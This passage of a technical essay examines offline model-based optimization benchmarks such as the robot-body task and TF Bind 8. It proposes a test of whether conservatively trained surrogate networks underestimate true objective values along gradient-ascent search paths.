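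A simulator scores each robot body while a learned controller drives it. The benchmark's creators trained the Ant controller on random variations of a standard body, with a standard deviation of 3% of the design range, but began collecting the dataset from wider variations, with a standard deviation of 7.5%. An unusual body might therefore score badly because the controller has never driven anything like it, even if a controller trained for that body would do well. This would favor methods that stay near the data, and conservative training helps most on the robot bodies.

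The protein task hardly separates the methods. Eight of the ten methods in the 2021 comparison scored 0.864 or 0.865 on it.

The benchmark hides the best designs from the training data, which may also make the lower bound easier to satisfy. Once training settles, the bound can hold only if the search does not make designs worse on average. The benchmark selects training designs for their low values, so some of their neighbors are likely to be better. If a dataset already contained the best designs in a region, the search would have less room for improvement and the risk of overestimation would be greater.

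In their survey of the field, Kim and colleagues list more robust and realistic benchmarks first among directions for future work. They note that mathematical test functions are exact and take little compute to evaluate, but tend to be smoother than real problems, where, for example, changing a single amino acid can abruptly alter a protein's properties.

### What a direct test would record

The theorem is about mathematical functions, so exactness matters more than realism when testing it. TF Bind 8 is a good candidate because every possible eight-letter sequence has a measured value. A researcher could evaluate a trained surrogate on all of them and count how many it overestimates. However, the search works on continuous numbers that represent letter probabilities, so an ascent point must be converted into a sequence before it has a true value. The surrogate's prediction can change in the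 conversion, so the test should record the prediction both before and after.

Analytic functions avoid this problem. Qian and colleagues use two of them, Rastrigin and Rosenbrock, with 5 to 20 coordinates. For each, they draw 50,000 random points, remove the best 40% and keep the rest as the dataset. They evaluate every point on the search paths, but report the quality and smoothness of the paths, not prediction errors. A researcher could use the same setup to test the lower bound, because the Lipschitz constant can also be calculated. Rastrigin, for example, has a slope of at most about 73 in each coordinate over the region they use, so its constant is at most about 73√d before rescaling. The researcher could then check whether L̂ is much larger than L.

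For each trained network, the test would record the following:

| Quantity | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Average of f̂ − f over ascents from all training designs | Whether the expected lower bound holds |
| The same average for a network trained without the penalty | Whether the penalty is responsible |
| Share of ascent points with f̂ > f | How far the surrogate is from a pointwise bound |
| f̂ − f at the design the search returns | Whether the designer's own choice is protected |
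| α, τ and the average true change during the ascent | Why the bound holds or fails |

The test in the first row needs ascents that start from a random sample of all training designs. Starting only from the best 128 would measure a different average, because the theorem's distribution μ also includes ascents from poor designs. For the second row, the researcher should evaluate the ordinary network at both its own ascent points and the conservative model's. Otherwise, a change in where the search ends could be mistaken for a change in the predictions.

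The sample must be large enough to detect a small average error. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 and their average is 0.1, about 400 independent ascent points are needed for the average to be two standard errors from zero. That many points are easy to evaluate when the objective is an analytic function. The researcher should also repeat the training with several random seeds and report each result separately, because the theorem applies to each trained network and an average over networks could hide failures.

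The last row would test the earlier conclusion that, if α stays above zero, the average prediction at the ascent points settles τ standard deviations above the average label. With τ = 0.5, if the true objective at those points averages 0.8 standard deviations above the average label, the bound should hold, with an average underestimate of 0.3. If it averages only 0.3 above, the bound should fail, with an average overestimate of 0.2. Repeating the test with fixed values of α would show whether more conservatism eventually makes the underestimate smaller, as it did in the worked examples.

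The researcher should test more than one objective, including pairs that have the same values at every recorded design but different values where the search goes. The earlier line example used such a pair, and the bound held for only one of the two.

Trabucco and colleagues could have run a first version of the test in 2021 with almost no extra work. For their stability experiment, they had already computed the true value of the designs at every ascent step. If they had also saved the surrogate's predictions for those designs, they could have checked whether it overestimated the ones that a designer would actually build.
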